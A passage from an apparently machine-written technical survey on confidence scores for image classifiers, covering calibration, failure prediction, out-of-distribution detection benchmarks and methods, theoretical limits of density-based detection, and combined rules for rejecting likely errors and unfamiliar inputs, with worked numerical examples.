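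Their variant can change the ranking in a more useful way, because it gives each class its own temperature. Classes with overconfident predictions get a higher temperature than underconfident ones. The 200 lesions from the section on calibration, all with a score of 80%, show how this can help. The classifier was right about 90% of those it labelled benign and 70% of those it labelled melanoma, but the equal scores give an AUROC of 0.5. Changing the scores to 90% for benign and 70% for melanoma makes each class calibrated and raises the AUROC to 0.66. An adjustment based on the score alone could not do this, because it would give all 200 lesions the same new score. On Tiny-ImageNet, the class-wise method did better than ordinary temperature scaling mainly when experts handled between 15% and 40% of the images.

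Dadalto and colleagues found a larger gain for a score called Doctor, which measures uncertainty as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. Temperature scaling lowered Doctor's FPR95 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 55.4%. Their own pairwise score, REL-U, worsened slightly, from 51.7% to 53.0%. On the CIFAR datasets, the changes were small and went in both directions.

The ImageNet model was unusually badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.41 before scaling and 0.03 afterwards. Ao and colleagues measured only 0.042 for an uncalibrated ResNet-50 on the same dataset. A large correction over 1,000 classes can change the confidence ranking of many more inputs than a small correction over ten classes, so the gain is plausible. However, the gain is weak evidence that calibration would help a typical model.

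Differences in accuracy between models can also mislead. Dadalto and colleagues object to comparisons that test each detection method on a different model, because the models then make different numbers of errors. A difference in accuracy explains mixup's better AURC on CIFAR-100, but not its much worse AURC on CIFAR-10, where the mixup network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Accuracy cannot explain the temperature scaling results either, because scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged.

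### Methods that improve both

Some training methods improve both calibration and the ranking of correct predictions above wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues looked for "flat minima", parameter settings where small changes barely increase the loss. They reasoned that small parameter changes are unlikely to overturn a correct prediction with a large lead over the other classes, so training for flatness might preserve the confidence of correct predictions while lowering that of wrong ones.

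Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, replaces the usual training step:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of images.
2. Move the parameters a short, fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Calculate the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

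The second technique, stochastic weight averaging, averages the parameters from several points late in training. For ResNet110, the combination gave these results:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 3.8% | 0.901 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | FMFP | 94.4% | 0.5% | 0.941 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73.3% | 15.0% | 0.849 | 89.1 |
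| CIFAR-100 | FMFP | 75.6% | 2.3% | 0.874 | 67.1 |

Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of that improvement in AURC came from better ranking. FMFP also largely prevented what the researchers call "reliable overfitting", in which AUROC falls late in training while test accuracy continues to rise. They support the method with a mathematical bound linking flatness to the error rate on new data, but the bound concerns accuracy, so the evidence for better ranking comes from the experiments. Calibration improved unevenly. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, ECE fell only from 7.1% to 5.8%, while the Correctness Ranking Loss of Moon and colleagues reached 3.5%.

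Ensembles can improve the ranking of predictions by confidence because they lower confidence on inputs where their members disagree. Suppose that five networks each give 95% to their preferred class on a two-class problem. The averaged confidence is 95% for an input on which all five agree, but 59% for one on which they split three to two. Any one of the networks would have given both inputs 95%.

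Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SURE*, combined several of these ideas. Their recipe uses both flat-minima techniques and the Correctness Ranking Loss. It also includes a form of mixup that adds blended images to the ordinary ones instead of replacing them, and a final layer that compares only the directions of feature vectors, ignoring their lengths. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, right against wrong | AURC |
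|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.870 | 69.4 |
| FMFP | 77.8% | 0.886 | 55.0 |
| SURE | 80.5% | 0.887 | 45.8 |

SURE's advantage over FMFP here came almost entirely from higher accuracy. SURE's parts also depend on one another. When Li and colleagues used the new final layer alone, it lowered accuracy and raised AURC to 78.1, but the full recipe had the best AURC of all the combinations they tried.

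The recipe didn't improve every model's confidence ranking. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a pretrained transformer from 98.3% to 98.9% but lowered its AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. AURC still improved slightly, so someone looking only at that metric would have missed the worse ranking. Li and colleagues found better failure prediction in most cases but did not measure calibration, so their results don't establish that the full recipe improves both.

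### Repairing the ranking after training

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so it is attractive to change only the confidence score. Logit normalisation divides an input's largest logit by the overall size of its logits and uses the result as the score. For example, an input with logits of 8, 6 and −14 and another with logits of 1.8, −0.9 and −0.9 both have an MSP of 0.88. Dividing each top logit by the Euclidean length of its logits gives scores of 0.47 and 0.82, so the input with the larger top logit now ranks lower.

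Logit normalisation counteracts the imbalance from label smoothing, which holds down the top logit too much on inputs that the network is likely to get right. Xia and colleagues found that normalisation effectively reversed the damage on ImageNet. Earlier work had found that it helped only some models, and Xia and colleagues' analysis suggests that this is because it corrects a distortion that not every model has.

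A network's outputs can contain much of the information needed to find its errors even when the MSP misses it, and other scores can recover it. Dadalto and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with mixup on CIFAR-10 and measured an FPR95 of 60% for the MSP and 19% for REL-U, which they had tuned on held-out predictions from the same network. With ordinary training, the FPR95s were 26% and 14%.

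## What does out-of-distribution detection detect?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors respond to unusual outputs or internal features in a model. Inputs from new classes often produce both, especially when they look nothing like the training data. When a new class resembles a known one, the outputs and features can look normal, and detectors miss many more of these inputs.

### How a benchmark works

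Most benchmarks treat the test images of one dataset as in-distribution and images of other classes from other datasets as OOD. The detector gives every image a confidence score and flags those below a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of such tests, divides the OOD datasets into near and far. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near datasets show other everyday objects, and the far ones show digits, textures or scenes.

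ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for a clear division by content, so Zhang and colleagues called a dataset near if existing detectors did badly on it. Part of the gap between near and far results on ImageNet therefore comes from how they sorted the datasets. The near datasets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far ones are iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) instead lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near.

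The usual metrics are the same as for failure prediction, but they compare in-distribution images with OOD images. AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution image has a higher confidence score than a random OOD image. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 images of known conditions and 50 of unknown ones, and its detector has an FPR95 of 60%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the known-condition images, the detector flags 50 of those images and 20 of the unknown-condition images, and it misses the other 30 unknown-condition images.

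Zhang and colleagues define FPR95 the other way round, as the share of in-distribution images the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD images. The choice of convention changes FPR95 but not AUROC, so FPR95 values are safest to compare within a single paper.

### Scores from outputs, features and densities

**Outputs.** The simplest scores are the MSP and the maximum logit, which is the highest of the logits z₁ to z_K. The energy score combines all the logits:

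E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is usually 1. In-distribution inputs tend to have lower energy, so −E(x) serves as the confidence score.

The lesion classifier with logits of 2, 0.5 and 0 has an MSP of 0.74 and an energy of −2.31. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the MSP unchanged but raises the maximum logit to 12 and lowers the energy to −12.31. The maximum logit and energy therefore depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax function discards. When T is 1, −E(x) equals the top logit minus the logarithm of the MSP, so if two inputs have the same top logit, the one with the lower MSP gets the more confident energy score.

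**Features.** Other scores use h(x), the network's internal representation of the input, usually from the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method works as follows:

1. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class in the training data.
2. Estimate one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class averages.
3. For a new input, compute its distance to each class: d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).
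4. Use the negative of the smallest distance as the confidence score.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot. If the directions are uncorrelated, a difference of 2 adds 1 to the distance along a direction with variance 4, but 16 along one with variance 0.25. The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from h(x) to the k-th closest training example, and does not assume that each class forms a single cluster.

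Newer detectors often combine several signals. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) describe one called PRISM in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. PRISM joins features from early and late layers and finds the main directions in which the training features vary. For each input, it multiplies the Mahalanobis distance within those directions by the squared length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside them. A high product means that the input is unusual in both respects.

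**Training with outliers.** Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

average loss on labelled images + α × average loss on outliers

The training target for every outlier is a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, so the network learns to make uncertain predictions on outliers. The constant α sets the weight of outliers in training.

**Density.** A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs without needing class labels. Its estimate of the density p(x), also called the likelihood of x, can serve as a confidence score.

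### Results on near and far datasets

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. These are some of the AUROCs for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.771 | 0.876 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
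| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH removes many of the network's late-layer activations before computing an energy score. It was the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling helped a little, so better calibration does little to help detect new classes.

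Far datasets chosen by content can be harder to detect than near ones. On CIFAR-100, the MSP had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near datasets and 0.778 on the far ones.

A detector that works well on one network may not work well on another. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.47 for ASH on a Swin Transformer, which is worse than random guessing. The paper's own detector, which builds on a measure of diversity, had an average FPR95 of 56% on the near datasets and 28% on the far ones, compared with 71% and 49% for the MSP.

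Other recent results show the same gap. In *TriScore*'s (2026) comparison, the generalised entropy score GEN had AUROCs of 0.728 on SSB-hard and 0.852 on NINCO, but 0.88 to 0.94 on the far datasets. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal from the network's features to existing scores, which raised GEN's AUROC from 0.830 to 0.850 on near datasets and from 0.900 to 0.919 on far ones.

Krumpl and colleagues note that many detectors do markedly worse on medical and industrial images than on natural images. They report that PRISM, using the same settings for all tests, had the best average AUROC across the three types.

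### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot fully solve the problem, because a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its known classes apart, and those features may not distinguish a new class from them.

Output scores measure uncertainty about which known label fits. A photograph of a dog on a sofa may have two correct labels, so a good classifier should split its probability between them, even though it knows both classes. Li and colleagues tested whether output scores could distinguish ImageNet photographs with several correct labels from images in ImageNet-OOD, a set drawn from other classes. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

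The opposite error occurs when a classifier is confident about a new class. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. The maximum logit, energy and entropy scores each had an average above 60%.

The problem also affects text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of examples from a different dataset, which was based entirely on image captions.

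Some detectors also flag images of known classes when their quality or style changes. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution test set, the MSP's AUROC on ImageNet's near-out-of-distribution datasets fell from 0.760 to 0.608.

Detectors that use a network's features can fail for a similar reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Dogs had almost the same features as cats, because the training hadn't required the network to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of just 0.537.

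Li and colleagues tested how much useful information the features contained by training a linear classifier on features from both in-distribution and OOD images. Even with OOD images to train on, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from the hardest OOD images. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is a slight overstatement, because a nonlinear method might separate features that a linear one cannot. Earlier layers may also contain information that the final features have lost, which is why PRISM uses several layers.

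Useful information can also be hard to find among irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose which feature directions to keep, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions that helped detect one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Krumpl and colleagues found a similar problem with methods that learn a weight for each layer. The best weights depended on the OOD images used to choose them.

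The critique shows that these scores measure novelty only indirectly, but they can still be useful. ASH, for example, reaches an AUROC of 0.957 on the far out-of-distribution datasets for ImageNet, where the new classes look very different from the training classes.

### Confidence far from the training data

Another failure concerns extreme values rather than new classes. In *Know Your Limits* (2021), Ulmer and Cinà studied networks that use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, its logits are a linear function of the input:

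z = Vx + a

If one input feature keeps growing while the others stay fixed, the input eventually enters and stays in a region where each logit changes at a constant rate. If V has no zero entries, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity and the softmax probabilities settle at fixed values. If each logit also changes at a different rate, the MSP approaches 1.

For example, suppose a two-class model has logits of 0.5x and 0.2x + 1, where x is the width of a lesion in millimetres. At 10 mm, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.88. If someone misplaces a decimal point and enters 100 mm, the MSP is almost exactly 1, even though the training data may contain no such value.

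Ulmer and Cinà proved that scores from ensembles and dropout, including the entropy of the averaged prediction and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, also settle at fixed values. A fixed score can still indicate uncertainty, as it does when the members of an ensemble settle on different classes.

The theorem applies to features that can grow without limit, such as faulty measurements in a patient's record. It has little bearing on new classes of photograph, because pixel values have a fixed range. It also does not cover networks with other types of unit, or cases where a feature stops affecting one of the logits.

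### Why density is not enough

Generative models can fail to detect out-of-distribution inputs, although they seem better suited to the task than classifiers because they estimate how common an input is rather than which label fits. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs.

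Part of the problem is that low density is not the same as a high probability of being OOD. Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is OOD:

π / (1 − π) × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

A model of the training data estimates only p_in, not the ratio p_out/p_in. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for in-distribution values and on 2 for OOD values. The values 2 and −2 have the same in-distribution density, but the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. A perfect model of p_in would give the two values the same score and have an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking by the ratio would give 0.921.

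The density p_in alone gives the right ranking if OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, because p_out is then constant. But whether they are spread evenly depends on which quantity is measured. Lesions spread evenly by width are not spread evenly by area, and a density over widths can rank the same lesions differently from a density over areas. The ratio p_out/p_in gives the same ranking for both.

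High density can also be misleading when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The image in which every number is zero has the highest density, but nearly all random images lie about 55 units away from it. A detector that checked for this typical distance would flag the all-zero image, but one that checked the average of the numbers would not. Li and colleagues argue that the choice of which property to check is often arbitrary.

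In their experiments, models that fit the training data better were sometimes worse at detecting out-of-distribution images. As they gradually worsened the fit of bell-shaped clusters to ImageNet features, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, detected iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

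Detectors trained only on in-distribution data also face theoretical limits. In 2022, Fang and colleagues defined detection as learnable if an algorithm trained only on in-distribution examples can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error, given enough examples. They proved that detection is learnable only if a single detector can achieve the lowest possible error on in-distribution and OOD inputs at the same time.

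No such detector exists when the two distributions overlap. With the two bell curves, a threshold can avoid all errors on in-distribution values by accepting everything, or all errors on OOD values by rejecting everything, but it can't do both. Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the OOD inputs could be almost anything. Fang and colleagues found some settings where it is learnable, such as a finite set of possible inputs with no overlap and a sufficiently flexible family of detectors. Useful detectors therefore depend on assumptions about what the OOD inputs will be like.

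### Broader pretraining

One response to the critique is to train on much more varied data, so that the network learns features its known classes don't require. Zhang and colleagues found that DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large collection of unlabeled images, detected OOD images better than a comparable network trained only on ImageNet, on both near and far datasets. In tests by Li and colleagues, the MSP's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 56% with the largest DINOv2 model and 83% with an 18-layer ResNet. However, the linear classifier still could not fully separate the two groups using the DINOv2 model's features.

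Some of the gain from pretraining may arise because the model has already seen the "new" classes. Li and colleagues found that performance on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply in models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD's images are drawn. Such pretraining can still help in practice if it also covers the new classes a system will encounter, but a test on classes seen in pretraining measures recognition of known objects more than detection of unknown ones.

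Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a harder test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, from labelling errors in ImageNet's validation set. They reviewed 2,597 images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes, and kept 655 that clearly show something else. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but is labelled as an electric ray. Because these images come from the same source as the in-distribution ones, detectors cannot rely on differences in how the datasets were collected.

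For one of the strongest classifiers, Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of 21 detectors separately for each dataset. The lowest FPR95 was 1.2% on iNaturalist plants, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images. These figures are optimistic, because a real user would have to choose a detector without seeing the test results. The new images are unusually hard, since people had mistaken them for known classes.

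### Naming what might turn up

Vision-language models offer another way to bring in outside knowledge. Models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions, and place both in a shared feature space. They can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the known classes. A method called NegLabel also compares it with "negative labels", the names of things outside those classes:

s(x) = Σ_known exp(sim(x, t) / τ) / Σ_all exp(sim(x, t) / τ)

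Here sim is the similarity between the image and a label t, the sum in the denominator covers both known and negative labels, and τ is 0.01. If the similarity is 0.30 for the known label "electric ray" and 0.32 for the negative label "Denison barb", and no other label comes close, the score is 0.12 and the detector can flag the image. Without "Denison barb", the score would be close to 1.

The choice of negative labels matters a great deal. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists on their 655 images, using eight vision-language models:

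| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None, using the best output score for each model | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike the known classes | 74.6% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model (EOE) | 70.2% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct labels of the OOD images | 13.8% |

The last row shows that the models' features can separate most of these images from the known classes once the right names are available, although this does not provide a usable detector. This result limits the critique by Li and colleagues, which mainly concerns classifiers that learn only from their known classes.

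Outliers that closely resemble the known classes may be less useful for detecting far cases. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses language models to suggest outlier labels, and for far detection it keeps those least similar to the known classes. Near cases remain harder for vision-language detectors. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures but 0.842 on NINCO. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.92 on OpenImage-O for two earlier methods, but 0.73 and 0.75 on NINCO.

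Developers can also train a classifier with outlier images, a method called outlier exposure. It works best when these images resemble the OOD inputs that the system will receive. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 0.803 to 0.883 on near datasets, one of which closely resembled the training outliers. On far datasets, the AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814, and several methods that used no outliers did better. Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate on altered images of known classes.

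Adding an "unknown" class has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Even training on outliers that closely match the test outliers doesn't always help. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained the final stage of a CIFAR-10 detector on random noise and some images of house numbers, then tested it on other house numbers, new object classes and noise. Training on noise alone gave an average AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.937 when house numbers were included. On the test house numbers, the AUROC was also slightly higher with noise alone, at 0.922 compared with 0.916.

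## Are unfamiliar inputs and likely errors the same thing?

Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors are different. A classifier can assign low confidence to an ordinary input and very high confidence to one unlike anything in its training data. The best rule for rejecting likely errors therefore differs from the best rule for rejecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and scores designed for OOD detection are often worse at finding errors.

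### Two optimal rules

For failure prediction, the optimal rule is Chow's, which rejects an input when no class is probable enough. For OOD detection, Zhu and colleagues show that if both kinds of mistake cost the same, the optimal rule rejects an input when

p_in(x) / p_out(x) < π / (1 − π)

As before, p_in and p_out are the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and π is the share of inputs that are OOD. Chow's rule depends on how the probability is divided among the known classes, but the density rule does not.

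Suppose a classifier's inputs are single numbers from two equally likely classes. The inputs in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −2 for one class and +2 for the other.

- **The input 0** has a density of 0.054. Only about 5% of in-distribution inputs have a lower density, so 0 is fairly typical. But both classes have a probability of 50%, so any answer is a coin toss.
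- **The input 8** has a density of about 3 in a billion. Yet if it does belong to one of the two classes, the chance that it belongs to the one centred on −2 is about 1 in 80 trillion.

If a rejection costs 0.2 and an error costs 1, Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.35 and 0.35. The density rule also requires an assumption about OOD inputs. If they make up 10% of all inputs and are spread evenly between −10 and 10, the density rule rejects inputs below −4.7 or above 4.7, so the two rules never reject the same input.

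More training data would not make the classifier less certain about 8. With enough examples, every member of an ensemble would place the boundary near 0 and agree about 8. Li and colleagues found a similar effect in a three-class image classifier. As they added in-distribution training data, a method that estimates epistemic uncertainty got worse at OOD detection, until it did little better than a single network.

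The two rules can also agree. If the classes were centred on −4 and +4, the density at 0 would be only 0.00013, and both rules would reject an input there. Zhu and colleagues argue that this agreement makes the MSP a strong baseline for both tasks. The MSP can catch OOD inputs that fall between known classes, but not those far out on one side, such as 8.

### OOD scores as error predictors

Zhu and colleagues tested whether OOD scores could find a classifier's errors on ordinary test images. These are the AUROCs for right against wrong answers, using ResNet110:

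| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Maximum logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ReAct | 0.799 | 0.749 |
| ODIN | 0.795 | 0.690 |

ReAct caps the network's highest late-layer activations, and ODIN combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input. All five scores came from the same trained networks, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the results. Outlier exposure, which changes the training, came closer to the MSP on CIFAR-100 but was still worse, at 0.838. The OOD methods also did worse than the MSP on the other two network types and on ImageNet.

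Energy does worse because it measures the overall level of the logits. Suppose a two-class network gives one image logits of 10 and 10, and another 9 and 0. The MSPs are 0.5 and 0.9999, but the energy score gives the first image more confidence, 10.7 against 9.0. Two high logits suggest that the image is familiar, but they don't show which class is right. For outlier exposure, Zhu and colleagues suggest that training a network to separate known classes from outliers brings the confidence of its right and wrong answers closer together.

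The usual OOD test can favor a score that is worse at detecting errors, because it requires the detector to accept every in-distribution image, including misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on iNaturalist plants. Energy beat the MSP on the usual test. When they compared only correctly classified images with the plants, the AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.941 for energy and 0.942 for the MSP. Energy's advantage came from giving misclassified images more confidence, and it was worse at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.821 compared with 0.904 for the MSP.

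### Should a detector look for errors or novelty?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that the purpose of a detector that monitors a classifier is to stop wrong answers, so researchers should test how well it does that. They also point out that the boundary of "out-of-distribution" is unclear. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 94% accurate on the original images, 80% at a brightness factor of 2 and 38% at a factor of 4. A detector that flagged every image at a factor of 2 would reject four right answers for each wrong one.

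They then used the true labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and tested it with two networks on 27 combinations of in-distribution and OOD data. When the OOD images showed new classes, the classifier could not be right about them, so every flag was justified. But in most of these tests, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. These missed errors were all on in-distribution images. When the OOD images were altered versions of known classes, the detector missed a larger share of errors and flagged many correct answers.

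The share of a classifier's errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose the classifier gets 500 of 10,000 in-distribution images wrong. If 10,000 images of new classes also arrive, it gets all of those wrong too, and the detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 arrive, the detector catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

Jaeger and colleagues share this view and add that the usual OOD test rewards a detector for accepting in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong. They recommend leaving those images out of tests on new classes, so that the results reflect only how well the detector handles the new classes.

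Detecting novelty itself is still useful, both in pure anomaly detection, where there is no classifier, and in some classification tasks. For example, if a patient has a disease that is not on a classifier's list, any label the classifier assigns will be wrong, so detecting the novelty also detects the error.

Novelty can also show where more data would help. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) note in *Unified uncertainty calibration* that new training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. In the two-class example, more labels at 0 would only confirm that the classes are equally likely there, while labels at 8 might reveal a new class. An unfamiliar image can therefore be worth labelling even if the classifier classified it correctly.

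Engineers may also want to know when a system leaves the conditions they designed it for. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, propose three kinds of monitor and apply them to a system that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- One checks whether conditions such as weather and lighting are within specified limits.
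- One looks for inputs that meet those limits but differ from the training data.
- One looks for signs that the model itself is failing.

Three of the five researchers had also worked on the paper by Guérin and colleagues, but here they treat OOD detection as a complement to error detection.

Judging flags by the classifier's errors is therefore right if a flag only leads someone to check an answer, but not if engineers use it to decide which images to collect or when to retest the system.

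### A combined rule

Xia and Bouganis study a task they call selective classification in the presence of OOD data, in which a system should reject both likely errors and OOD inputs. The system doesn't need to tell the two apart, so it can use a single score for both.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the optimal rule. Suppose that a wrong answer on an in-distribution input costs 1, accepting an OOD input costs b, and rejecting an in-distribution input costs c. The system should then reject x if

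(1 − max η_k(x)) + b × π / (1 − π) × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c

Here η_k(x) is the true probability of class k if the input is in-distribution. The rule adds the chance of an error to b times the odds that the input is OOD. It reduces to Chow's rule without the OOD term and to a threshold on the density ratio without the error term.

In the two-class example, with the same OOD inputs as before, b = 1 and c = 0.2, the results are:

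| Input | Chance of error | Odds of being OOD | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Reject |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Accept |
| 8 | Almost 0 | 1.8 million | 1.8 million | Reject |

At 0.4, neither risk alone exceeds 0.2, but together they do.

A threshold on the MSP can't generally reproduce this rule, because the softmax function divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of belonging to a new class, and 9% and 1% chances of belonging to two known ones. A classifier trained on only the two known classes would give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Its MSP would be higher for this input than for one that certainly belongs to a known class but has a 70–30 split between the two. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that in some cases no MSP threshold gives the optimal decisions.

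Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a practical score called SIRC, which multiplies two signals:

−(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−(S − a) / σ))

S is a second score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs, such as the size of the feature vector. σ is the standard deviation of S on in-distribution data, and a is 3σ below the average of S on that data. For an input with an MSP of 0.9, the SIRC score is −0.105 if S is average and −2.1 if S is 6σ below average. In tests with ResNet-50, one version of SIRC raised the average AUROC for separating right answers from OOD images from 0.910 to 0.926, and it still separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well.

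Multiplication works poorly when the MSP is almost 1. At 8 in the two-class example, 1 − MSP is about 10⁻¹⁴, so even a very unusual S would barely change the result. The optimal rule adds the two risks, so it rejects an input if either one is large.

However, the additive rule works well only with a good estimate of the density ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with eight OOD datasets, using existing OOD scores in place of the true ratio. With one score, the rule clearly beat SIRC on five datasets but did worse on the other three. With another, it did worse than plain MSP on all eight.

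### What the methods must know about the mix

The combined rule requires the share of OOD inputs, π, which users rarely know and which may change. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, avoid this by fixing the minimum share of in-distribution inputs that the system must accept, t. The user also chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for accepted OOD inputs. The optimal score is then

(chance of error) + α × t / (1 − α) × p_out(x) / p_in(x)

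and the system rejects inputs whose score is too high. A hospital could therefore require answers for 90% of lesions of known types without knowing how often unknown types arrive. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) similarly proves that several formulations of the problem share one class of optimal rules.

The limits on learning OOD detection from in-distribution data also apply here. Franc and colleagues proved that no method can learn a nearly optimal combined rule from in-distribution data alone if the OOD inputs could follow any distribution. Methods that use only in-distribution data, including SIRC, therefore work well only if their scores happen to suit the OOD inputs they receive.

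Developers can learn more from an unlabelled sample of the inputs that a system receives in use. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the density ratio as follows:

1. Train a model to distinguish in-distribution examples from the unlabelled sample. Its output gives the ratio of the sample's density to p_in.
2. Calculate this ratio for examples that are clearly in-distribution. Because p_out is zero there, it equals the in-distribution share of the sample.
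3. For a new input, subtract that share from the ratio and divide by the OOD share. The result is p_out/p_in.

For example, if the in-distribution share is 0.9 and a new input has a ratio of 1.5, then p_out/p_in is (1.5 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 6. In tests on CIFAR-100, this method often did best when the sample contained the same kind of OOD images as the test set. When the OOD images were of different kinds, versions that used only in-distribution data often did better.

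Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object to systems that reject every input above a fixed level of epistemic uncertainty, even if it is easy to classify. Their method, unified uncertainty calibration, needs no OOD data. It takes held-out in-distribution images, relabels the 5% with the highest epistemic uncertainty as an extra "reject" class, and learns a function that turns this uncertainty into a logit for that class. If two images both have a reject logit of 4, the system can classify one whose top class logit is 5 and reject one whose top class logit is 3.

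Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz report that this method outperformed the fixed threshold on a range of ImageNet tests. But it treats the most unusual known images as OOD inputs and fits its probabilities to data in which these images make up 5%. Those probabilities may be wrong if, say, 30% of real inputs are OOD.

### Testing on a mix of inputs

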